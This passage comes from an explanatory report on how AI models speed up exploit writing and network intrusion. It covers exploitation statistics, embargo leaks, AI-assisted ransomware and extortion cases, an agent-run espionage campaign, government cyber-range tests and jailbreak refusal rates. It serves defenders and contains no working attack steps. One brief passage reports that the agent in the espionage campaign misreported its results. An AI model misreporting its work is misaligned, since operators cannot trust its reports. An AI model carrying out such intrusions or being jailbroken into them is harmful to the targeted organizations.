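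Large organizations typically take 30 to 60 days to install updates because they have to test each one and plan how to undo it if something breaks, according to *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* (2026) by CERT-EU, the security service for European Union institutions. A 60-day cycle was tolerable while attackers needed about as much time to turn a patch into an attack.

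*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley and colleagues, 2008) showed that software could do much of the attacker's work. Its system compares a program before and after a patch, finds the checks that the fix added, calculates an input that would fail one of them, and tries that input on the old version. It produced exploits for five Microsoft programs from Microsoft's updates, typically within minutes. The method suited fixes that add a check on the input, and some of the exploits only crashed the program. IANS's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit in Active Campaign* (2026) reports that attackers have long automated patch analysis and exploit writing, and that AI is now shortening the work.

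General-purpose models can work from any kind of patch, and they have quickly become better at turning known flaws into working exploits. CERT-EU cites two measurements. On CVE-Bench, a set of real critical flaws that are already public, the best agents of 2025 succeeded 13 percent of the time, and OpenAI reported 90 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex less than a year later. In Anthropic's test on flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. An attacker would still need to escape Firefox's sandbox, but the test covered the part of the job that used to take weeks.

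### Google's count of exploited flaws

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published by Google Threat Intelligence Group on September 30, 2026, is the largest attempt to find this change in real attacks. The group, which tracks attackers for Google, compared vulnerability disclosures from January 2025 to August 2026 with the attacks it knew about, and gave each flaw its own risk rating.

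Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that monthly vulnerability disclosures doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,477 in July and 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited an average of 10.5 vulnerabilities a month in 2025 and 18 a month in 2026. Even so, Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that only 0.23 percent of the year's new flaws are known to have been attacked.

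Google attributes most of the growth to n-days. The table gives monthly averages. Its n-day figures are the totals minus the zero-days, and its split by risk comes from Google's counts of exploited high-risk flaws, which were 28 in all of 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026.

| Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | about 2.5 | about 7 |
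| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Rated high risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| Rated lower | 8.3 | 8.3 |

N-days nearly tripled and account for about 60 percent of the increase, although zero-days are still the majority of exploited flaws. Google counted 22 zero-days in August, while the other seven months averaged about nine, hardly more than in 2025.

The lower half of the table shows that all of the growth came from flaws that Google rates high risk, while the rate for other flaws did not change. Google gives that rating to flaws that attackers can exploit reliably, often on a wide scale, without major obstacles. We would expect this pattern if attackers have become faster at turning useful flaws into exploits but no more interested in less useful ones.

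Google's analysts wrote that "it is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible or efficient" to have AI tools study patches, announcements and sample exploits than to look for new zero-days, but they did not show that AI caused the change. Greig (2026) went further in The Record, describing hackers as getting better at using AI to scan patches.

### What Google found about flaws that AI discovered

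Google also tried to identify which new flaws AI had found. Half of the flaws it judged likely AI discoveries allowed remote code execution, compared with 26 percent of the others. Remote code execution lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine over a network.

| Google's risk rating | Likely found by AI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| Remainder (high or above) | 3% | 3% |

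AI discoveries were twice as likely to be medium risk but no more likely to be high risk, at least in the rounded figures. All of attackers' extra activity in 2026 targeted high-risk flaws, so the AI discoveries probably did not drive it.

Google cautions that public data undercount the vulnerabilities AI finds, because CVE records have no standard field for AI discovery and cloud companies often fix their own services without requesting a CVE number. It also notes that researchers point their agents at important infrastructure and at the boundaries between more and less privileged code, where serious flaws are more common anyway. The difference between 50 and 26 percent therefore reflects where people aim the agents as well as what the agents can do.

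### Four days at BeyondTrust

Google's study covers a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, which technicians use to control other people's computers remotely. Hacktron AI, an autonomous research agent, found the flaw in early 2026, and it allowed an attacker to run commands without logging in. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. Between them, the groups gained higher privileges, copied data out, and installed malware, including programs that mine cryptocurrency at the victim's expense.

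Google does not say that any of the six groups used AI. Remote-support software is an obvious target, and a flaw that needs no password is fairly easy to exploit, so skilled attackers could have done so within four days without AI. How the flaw was found may have had nothing to do with how quickly it was attacked. Google calls attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

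How the attackers had done it made no difference to customers. A company on a 30-day patch cycle would have been open to attack for up to 26 days. Hacktron's discovery made BeyondTrust's software safer for customers who updated in the first few days and more dangerous for the rest, unless an attacker had already found the flaw privately.

### VulnCheck's 1 percent

Two months before Google's study, the security company VulnCheck had reached a less alarming conclusion. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) started with 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery, taken from Anthropic's disclosures and a tracking project at Berkeley. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, compared with an overall rate of 1.4 percent for the first half of 2026. Garrity concluded that AI-found flaws are no more likely to be attacked than others, and that AI's effect so far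 was "real but modest".

VulnCheck's 1.3 percent and Google's 0.23 percent are not comparable, because VulnCheck records far more attacks. Comparing them would wrongly suggest that attackers are six times as keen on AI-found flaws. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in six months, while Google counted 141 in eight. A third of VulnCheck's are in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and most of those are in WordPress add-ons.

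Garrity's comparison is also flawed because it calculates the two rates differently. The overall rate divides the number of flaws first exploited in the half-year, however old, by the number published in that period, while the AI figure follows one group of mostly recent flaws. A fairer baseline would follow all recent flaws. Garrity found that about 200 of the half-year's roughly 35,000 new flaws, or 0.6 percent, came under attack within 31 days. By that standard, attackers may exploit AI-found flaws somewhat more often than average, which would be expected if researchers aim agents at important targets. But the AI figure is based on only 14 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.7 and 2.2 percent, and some of the flaws had been public for only weeks.

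The two companies also seem to disagree about speed, but both can be right. VulnCheck's count of flaws attacked within a month hardly rose, from 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025 to 200, while Google's count of n-days nearly tripled. Google's increase is four or five flaws a month, or about 27 in half a year, which would add only 13 percent to VulnCheck's much longer list. VulnCheck's data also stop in June, before monthly disclosures passed 10,000.

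VulnCheck did see attackers speed up on one measure. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. The growth in disclosures does not obviously explain this, because disclosures rose 45 percent from one half-year to the next while newly exploited flaws rose only 10 percent. Attackers may be interested in only a limited number of new flaws, or the attacks may still be coming, since they often follow disclosure by months or years. Garrity leaves both possibilities open.

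### What a negative time to exploit means

An 80-day median seems incompatible with the best-known number in this field. Mandiant, the Google company that investigates break-ins, calculates the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. Duo's *Attackers Are Getting Faster at Exploiting Flaws* gives the early figures, and Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives the one for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the 2024 figure, and Mandiant's own summary in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the latest.

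| Period | Average days from patch to first attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 |
| 2021–2022 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) |

The average can be negative because it includes zero-days, which attackers use before any patch exists. Suppose that of ten exploited flaws, attackers used seven 31 days before the patch and three 49 days after it. The average is

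(7 × −31 + 3 × 49) / 10 = −7

Anyone who patched within six weeks would have been in time for those three n-days. So a result of −7 does not mean that attackers exploit a typical flaw a week before its patch, and it covers only the small fraction of flaws that anyone attacks.

The average also moves when the mix of flaws changes, even if attackers work no faster. If s is the share of zero-days, z their average (a negative number) and n the average for n-days, then

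average = s × z + (1 − s) × n

Mandiant's average time from patch to exploitation fell from 32 days in 2021–2022 to 5 days in 2023, while zero-days rose from 62 to 70 percent of the flaws it analyzed. If, for illustration, attackers exploit zero-days an average of 10 days before the patch and other flaws 100 days after it, the average for 2021–2022 comes to 32 days. Raising the zero-day share to 70 percent, with attackers working at the same speed, lowers that average to 23 days. With these values, the change in mix explains about nine days of the 27-day fall, and faster attackers explain the rest. Mandiant gave both reasons. The earlier fall from 44 to 32 days is clearer evidence that attackers got faster, because the mix had barely changed.

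According to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, some of the dates are also Mandiant's own estimates, because companies often don't disclose when an attack began or give only the month or quarter. Mandiant's figures are probably conservative, since attacks tend to begin before anyone notices them.

Most of this decline cannot be due to AI, because attackers had already cut the average from 63 days to five by 2023, when language models were of little use for developing exploits. Mandiant's staff, who spent more than 500,000 hours on investigations in 2025, did not consider AI the direct cause of that year's breaches. Any speedup from models in 2026 adds to a trend that people had already produced without them.

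The average also omits attacks after the first one, which is when most victims of an n-day are hit. Help Net Security describes two flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint server that at least two groups exploited before Microsoft shipped its patches in July 2025. Three more groups began exploiting them afterwards. Mandiant's average counts these flaws as zero-days, but an organization that patched at once would have been protected from the last three groups.

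### An AI tool that starts from patches

In April 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group predicted that AI would let attackers of every skill level write exploits, and reported that sellers on underground forums were already advertising tools for this. In November, it found attackers using an AI system that analyzed security patches and produced exploits from them. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that the system worked with no human in the loop, and *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers used it in real attacks.

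The practice that Google called only possible in September therefore has at least one confirmed case. One tool can't show how common the practice is, or how much of the year's rise in n-days it explains. But it suggests that the number of patches an attacker can study now depends more on computing budget than on staff. Skilled people used to save their time for patches to popular software. When an exploit costs little, updates to obscure programs become worth studying too.

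### When a rumor is enough

Developers traditionally shorten their users' exposure by keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready. Whoever finds the flaw reports it privately, and everyone involved agrees to an embargo, which means saying nothing until a set date. In open source, the embargo often includes the people who package the software for different versions of Linux, so that they can all release the fix on the same day.

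*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an August 2026 account of how weak secrecy before a patch has become. Its author, Anil Madhavapeddy, helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml. He found that his own AI agents could find an exploit for a vulnerability "just by knowing roughly what it was about", and that he could have been using it well before the public patch. He concluded that attackers now seem to need only a rumor of a security problem. Simon Willison, commenting on the same post, thought this speed looked incompatible with the way open-source projects handle embargoes.

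A hint helps by narrowing the search. Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 Firefox files without knowing which of them held a flaw. Someone who hears of a problem in, say, the code that reads compressed images can run an agent on a few files repeatedly, knowing there is something to find. Madhavapeddy is an expert on his own software, so a stranger with the same hint might do worse, and his account is a single case. Still, the agent did the searching, and according to a reader's summary on Schneier's site, he was using Claude and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are not restricted to vetted defenders.

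Embargoes leak in proportion to their length and to the number of people who know. Suppose 50 people know about a flaw and each has a one-in-10,000 chance per day of letting something slip. Over 90 days the chance of at least one slip is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(50 × 90) ≈ 36%

and over seven days it is about 3 percent. These numbers are invented, but the old practice assumed that most slips were harmless, since a vague remark in a chat room told an outsider very little. If an agent can work from a vague remark, nearly every slip counts. In open source the developers may not even need to slip, since many projects prepare their fixes in public, where anybody can watch the code change days before the release.

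### Shorter secrets and faster updates

Shortening embargoes is the obvious response, but it leaves less time to prepare the fix, which is hard on small projects. *1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (Garrity, 2026) counts more than 150 of Anthropic's findings that had passed their disclosure deadline by July with nothing published, and only 27 patches released by maintainers for the 1,611 findings on a 90-day clock. Publishing the rest on schedule would have given attackers a list of unfixed flaws, but keeping them secret leaves more time for someone else's agent to find them. curl has resolved this for its less serious flaws by handling them in public from the start.

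Madhavapeddy's proposals, according to the same reader's summary, include developing fixes in private, releasing software continuously and virtual patching. Private development keeps attackers from seeing a fix before its release, but makes work somewhat harder for projects that depend on volunteers working in the open. Virtual patching puts a filter in front of a website to block malicious requests while the software behind it remains unrepaired. Companies that run such filters for many sites can update them in hours.

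Brumley and colleagues suggested in 2008 that a company could instead send out its update encrypted and release the short decryption key only when most machines had a copy, so that attackers and users could read the fix at the same time. This would help with closed software but is of little use where the source code is public.

The simplest response is to install fixes sooner, and some arithmetic shows how much it gains. Suppose an organization installs a fix on its machines at a steady rate over T days, and attacks begin on day t. A machine that gets the fix on day s is exposed for s − t days if s is later than t, and otherwise for none. Averaged over all machines, the exposure is

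(T − t)² / (2T) days

as long as T is greater than t. The table applies this to an exploit that takes 22 days, as in the RAND records, to the four days of the BeyondTrust case, and to an exploit that exists when the patch comes out.

| Time to finish patching | Attacks start on day 22 | Day 4 | Day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 12 days exposed | 26 | 30 |
| 30 days | 1 | 11 | 15 |
| 14 days | 0 | 3.6 | 7 |
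| 3 days | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Faster attackers cause the largest relative increase in exposure for the 30-day organization, whose average rises from one day to 11 when the exploit arrives on day 4 instead of day 22. The last column shows that quick patching helps even against a zero-day, because it limits how long attacks can continue once a fix exists, though it can't undo earlier attacks.

CERT-EU advises organizations to repair critical flaws in internet-facing systems within days, and to use filters, separated networks or temporary access restrictions wherever they cannot patch at once. It also recommends removing services that don't need to face the internet, which works however fast anyone writes exploits. The US government's directive for its own agencies is stricter in the worst cases. According to Garrity, it calls for fixes in as little as three days, depending on whether attackers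 are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much damage it does and whether the system is exposed to the public.

Nobody can treat every flaw this way. The 10,740 flaws disclosed in August come to about 350 a day, and an untested update can itself halt work at a hospital or factory. Because exploitation rates are low, defenders can rush only some patches. In Google's data, 14 percent of the flaws exploited in 2026 were in edge and security appliances, which sit between a company's network and the internet. Google rated more than 65 percent of those flaws high or critical. These appliances are a small share of most companies' equipment, so moving them to a three-day schedule is feasible.

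Patching quickly is not enough when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, because the patch fixes the flaw but may not remove an intruder who is already inside. After Citrix fixed two flaws in its NetScaler devices in September 2026 that attackers were already exploiting, Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, told customers to examine their systems for signs of a break-in before installing the patch.

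## Malware and network intrusion

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of a single machine. To steal a company's files or hold them to ransom, the attacker must then reach the machines that store them. That often means installing malware, which is software that spies, steals or does damage. Moving through a network and writing malware both used to take skilled people. But criminals could rent malware long before language models could write it, so models have changed malware less than they have changed intrusion.

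### Malware for rent

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. The larger gangs run it as a service. Their developers maintain the malware, a payment site and a site for publishing stolen data, and recruit "affiliates" who break into companies and deploy the malware. LockBit, one of the most active gangs of the early 2020s, worked this way. American prosecutors alleged in 2024 that its developer took 20 percent of each ransom and affiliates kept the rest. They said the gang had attacked more than 2,500 victims and collected at least $500 million.

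In the inequality from the first section, renting cuts the affiliate's one-time cost F to almost nothing and takes a fifth of the value V. An affiliate who owned equally good ransomware would keep the whole ransom. A model that writes malware could therefore raise that income by at most a quarter, from 80 cents on the dollar to 100. Owning beats renting when

F < 0.2 × n × p × V

where n × p × V is everything the criminal expects to collect. If the skilled labor for writing ransomware costs $30,000, owning it makes sense only for a criminal who expects more than $150,000. If a model cuts the cost to $1,000, the threshold falls to $5,000. The real gain is smaller, because the rent also pays for the payment site and for a name that persuades victims they will get their files back. Cheap malware thus matters most to small criminals and to people who want to become sellers.

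### A seller who could not write the product

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a person in Britain had used its model Claude to build ransomware and had sold it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have written or repaired the main components, such as the encryption, without Claude. A general-purpose model supplied the expertise, and the seller passed it on to customers who may have had even less skill than the seller. A buyer who pays $1,200 and collects more than $6,000 in ransoms keeps more money than one who gives up a fifth of each ransom instead. Anthropic's judgment of the seller's skill is well founded because it could read the seller's conversations with Claude. It couldn't observe the buyers this way, so the case doesn't show how well the ransomware worked for them.

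The same report described a criminal who used Claude as an agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The attacker threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting it, so the scheme needed no ransomware. Claude analyzed the stolen financial records and helped decide how much to demand, sometimes more than $500,000. Carlini and colleagues had expected models to make it affordable to tailor demands to each victim.

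### The first criminal zero-day believed to come from a model

On May 11, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI. As SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) explains, the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. The attackers planned to use it on many targets at once. Google told the tool's developers, who released a fix.

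Google is highly confident that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The evidence that a model helped write it is good, because the code contained an invented severity score, detailed help menus and textbook-style explanatory comments, which a criminal writing for private use would have little reason to include. The evidence that a model helped find the flaw is less direct. The flaw was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, which the developer had built into the login code. Language models are good at spotting such mistakes, but a skilled person could also have found this one by reading the code. Google does not think the criminals used its own model, Gemini, so it presumably had no record of their conversations and had to judge from the code.

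Reports give different reasons why the attack did not succeed, though they could both be true. SiliconANGLE writes that errors in the criminals' implementation probably got in the way. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that Google may have prevented the attack by discovering the plan. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* credits Big Sleep, Google's bug-finding agent, with finding the flaw first, but Google's post mentions Big Sleep only as one of the company's general defenses.

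According to The Next Web, Google said that the criminal group had a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation. The group apparently used a model to get the kind of exploit that, by RAND's figures, used to take weeks of a specialist's time or cost $50,000 to $100,000. It still lacked the skill or care to make the exploit work reliably. It would normally have needed its victims' passwords too, because the exploit bypassed only the second login check.

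In three malware programs that Google reported on, AI did supporting work of a kind that human programmers could already do. PROMPTSPY, which the security company ESET first identified in February 2026, infects Android phones and uses Gemini to decide where to tap on the screen. CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which attackers linked to Russia used against Ukrainian organizations, contain AI-written code that serves only to make them harder to recognize.

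### Handing over the break-in

In November 2025, Anthropic published the most detailed account of an intrusion run by AI agents. It said a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at four to six decision points in each campaign. The attackers relied mostly on freely available security tools and wrote little malware.

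The model presented public information as secret discoveries and sometimes reported login details that did not work. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

If a model does a share a of the work, the same people can run 1/(1 − a) times as many operations, or five times as many at 80 percent and ten times at 90. If checking the model's work takes people another 10 percent of the original work, they do 20 to 30 percent in all, and the multiplier falls to between 3.3 and 5. These figures are rough because a share of an operation's steps is not the same as a share of its labor, and the attackers presumably kept the hardest decisions for themselves. Outside researchers also complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that would let other companies check its account.

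A year later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a sharp increase in such attacks since September, with victims in several sectors. The attackers were using agent software that security testers had built for authorized work, together with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the tools gave typical attackers no ability they had lacked before. Attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. This is the pattern to expect if agents mainly reduce m, the cost per target.

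Three weeks before that announcement, experts had still not seen attacks increase in line with the surge in newly found flaws, though the NCSC's chief warned that incidents could soon rise to unprecedented numbers (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible because attackers may at first use agents for work they used to do by hand, in which case AI-assisted attacks grow before the total does. The agency's annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), also expects AI to raise attackers' speed and scale without changing their goals.

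Security tests over the summer accidentally produced evidence about real networks when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Many real organizations are evidently easier to break into than the networks testers build to challenge the best models.

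### Simulated networks, from April to December

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures intrusion skill on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack without help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company, in which the designers planted a 32-step attack route. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

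OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then doubled the earlier version's success rate. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, and was the first model to do so.

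Small gains in reliability can produce large jumps on a test like this. If a model completes each step with probability q and never gets a second try, it finishes all 32 with probability

q^32

which is 3 percent when q is 0.9, 72 percent when q is 0.99 and 97 percent when q is 0.999. On this simplified view, the improvement from three successes in ten to six in ten needed q to rise only from about 0.963 to 0.984. Real agents can retry a failed step, so the actual figures differ, but the same arithmetic explains why a model can go from failing nearly every time to succeeding nearly every time within a few months.

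AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend as well. The first estimate implies that task length grows about 2.8 times a year, and the second about 5.9 times.

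### Zero Energy

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI worked with the American security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC helped review the design. The network had separate zones for ordinary business, management systems and research, along with a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on its computers. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports that nobody deliberately planted a way in. AISI gave the models one objective, to gain administrator control of the Windows systems in the research zone, and no further guidance.

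| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated equipment fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve of its runs, so its true success rate on this network is likely above 78 percent. A model with a lower rate would succeed twelve times in a row less than one time in 20. These runs are much weaker evidence about its success rate on other networks.

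AISI was most struck that the models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the hardened services, testing them with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this on its earlier ranges. This goes beyond applying known techniques quickly, which is all the NCSC has reported from real attacks.

The result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that, without human help, can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical real-world systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end when told only the goal. Zero Energy tested the second ability.

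*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a less abrupt change. Average success in scenarios that require a complete attack rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On challenges involving real software and hardware, success at the "hard" level rose from 17 to 39 percent, and neither model solved a challenge at the top level. Steady progress can look like a leap when the test is a single network that models either solve or fail, and AISI concedes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

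### What the break-in used to cost

The weeks that a skilled team needs inside a hardened network are an effort-based defense. The model's median run cost $168, which would pay for less than two hours of one specialist's work at the $805 a day derived from the RAND study. If three specialists would have taken four weeks to reach the same goal, their labor would have cost about $48,000, nearly 290 times as much as the model's run.

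The human figure in that comparison is a guess, because AISI has not published a time for people attacking Zero Energy. Some coverage compared the model's five hours with the five months it took to build the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. Still, a human team would have had to finish in under two hours to match the model's cost, which is implausible for a network with no planted route.

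### What the test conditions leave open

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The results therefore describe what someone could do after getting around the safeguards, or with a comparable model that has none, rather than what a member of the public could do with the safeguards in place.

The institute also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The models still had no login details, but they effectively started inside the network. The test is therefore good evidence of how well models can move through a network, but weak evidence of how well they can break into one. Attackers often get in with a stolen password or through an unpatched flaw, as at BeyondTrust's customers. AISI plans to test the two stages separately in the next version.

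Zorz lists two other conditions that made the task easier. AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software had no patches from September 2026 or later. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 notes that this meant less to search but also fewer ways in. In real networks, attackers can exploit users' mistakes and old, forgotten systems like the one at Equifax.

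The models also had no internet access or human partner, which held them back. AISI did not measure how much they could help a skilled attacker. The institute treats its result as a minimum and thinks bigger budgets or better supporting software could improve it.

### Nights, weekends and the security team

The most important thing missing from the test was a security team to watch Zero Energy's alarms and respond to them. In a real company with good monitoring, analysts can disconnect a machine, cancel a stolen login and force the intruder to start again. The test does not show whether the models could have stayed hidden from analysts or kept going after losing access. AISI's earlier ranges also lacked a security team, and AISI noted that models on them faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

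Speed still matters for monitoring. A company whose analysts work from nine to five leaves its network unwatched for 16 hours every weeknight and 64 hours every weekend. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would fit into one night, and GPT-6 Astra's into a weekend. Intrusions used to take long enough to give a daytime team many chances to notice them, although the team at Equifax failed to notice one for about eleven weeks.

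Human monitoring varies widely in quality. In 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent its own attack teams against two organizations that run critical infrastructure. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), the teams gained control of central parts of both networks, although one organization's security team had detected and contained the first intrusion. The other organization's team noticed nothing. Two cases can't establish how often this happens, but they show that an organization with a security team can still get no warning.

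Companies could use their own agents to defend their networks overnight. But Martin quotes David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, who warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A defender's agent can stop the company's own work by wrongly disconnecting a server, while an attacker whose agent makes a mistake loses only one attempt. In its response to Zero Energy, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC says that progress in AI has changed the risk for every organization.

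### Known malware and suspicious behavior

Antivirus programs traditionally compare each file with a list of known malware. This works because attackers reuse their programs. If a gang uses one program against 100 companies and an analyst identifies it at the first, updating the list can protect the other 99. If the gang uses a different program against each company, the discovery protects nobody else. Criminals were selling ways to disguise malware long before language models, so this defense was already weak. The AI-written parts of CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM continue the old practice of disguising malware.

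Behavior-based detection flags programs and computers by what they do. A program that encrypts thousands of files in a few minutes is suspicious whoever wrote it, and so is an office computer that tries to log in to every server. Intruders need to do some of these things to reach their goals, so new code does not remove the evidence. AI agents may even be more conspicuous than people. Anthropic said that at the peak of the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human operator could match.

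The tests give less support to relying on automated detection alone. Zero Energy had automated protection running on its computers, and the two Astra models succeeded anyway. They might have been stopped if anyone had acted on an alert, but a small company that has such software and nobody to read its alerts is in much the same position as the simulated one. Irregular's set of 22 narrow challenges covered network attacks, exploitation and avoiding detection, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. Attackers could instruct an agent to work slowly to avoid detection, but that would give the security team back some of the time it had lost.

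### Cutting off the account

The provider of a hosted model can close an attacker's account, whereas sellers of criminal malware kits had no reason to cut off their customers. Anthropic banned the ransomware seller, the extortionist and the accounts behind the espionage campaign, and notified organizations targeted by the campaign. Google disabled the resources behind PROMPTSPY, malware that needs a connection to Gemini to navigate a phone.

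These bans came after harm had begun. The extortionist had already reached at least 17 organizations, and the spies had got into several. Refusals can come earlier. OpenAI tested its models with jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a model's rules, and reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59 percent chance of at least one success. Refusals therefore work much better alongside monitoring, because each attempt also gives the provider a chance to notice and close the account. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

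Providers can't do any of this for a model that an attacker has downloaded. In a summer 2026 comparison, AISI found that the downloadable models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. Downloadable models also cost less to run. According to The Decoder, an attempt to attack a simulated network using 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

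AISI cautioned that this gap may not predict how soon downloadable models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the same caution applies to later models. GPT-6 Astra was available by late September 2026. If the gap of four to seven months holds, a downloadable model with similar skill would appear between January and April 2027.

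## How the cases differ, and which side gains

In all five cases, a model now does work that used to need a specialist, and defenders can usually get the same model. The model helps them if they can run it before an attacker does and act on the result in time. The costs in this table come from the earlier sections.

| Case | Scarce expertise | What the model learned from | Cost | Can defenders run it first? | What slows defenders |
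|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | Private rules, and knowing which words they suit | Leaked passwords | About $1 of electricity to train one model | Yes for new passwords, no for databases already stolen | Old hashes in stolen copies; users who ignore warnings |
| Fuzzing | Choosing seeds and writing harnesses | Broad training data, including much code | About $22 in model fees per real bug | Yes, if somebody looks after the project | Checking crashes and writing fixes |
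| Vulnerability discovery | Reading unfamiliar code and spotting mistakes | The same | Roughly $670 to $3,800 per confirmed flaw, nearly all for human checking | Yes, and the developer has the source code | Judging reports and fixing flaws |
| Turning patches into attacks | Finding the flaw behind a fix and building an exploit | The same, plus the fix itself | No published figure | No, because the published fix is what attackers study | Testing and installing updates |
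| Malware and intrusion | Writing malware and moving through a network | The same | $168 for the median run on a hardened test network | Partly, by attacking their own networks | Reading alerts, and fear of halting the company's own work |

Price gives neither side much advantage, since a company can spend $168 testing its network as easily as a criminal can spend it on an attack. The last two columns matter more. A website can score a password before storing it, so the defense is in place before any attack begins. Mozilla's fixes for Firefox protect people only after they update. A company that attacks its own network gets a list of repairs, which its staff must make while the business keeps running.

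### From sparse to dense searching

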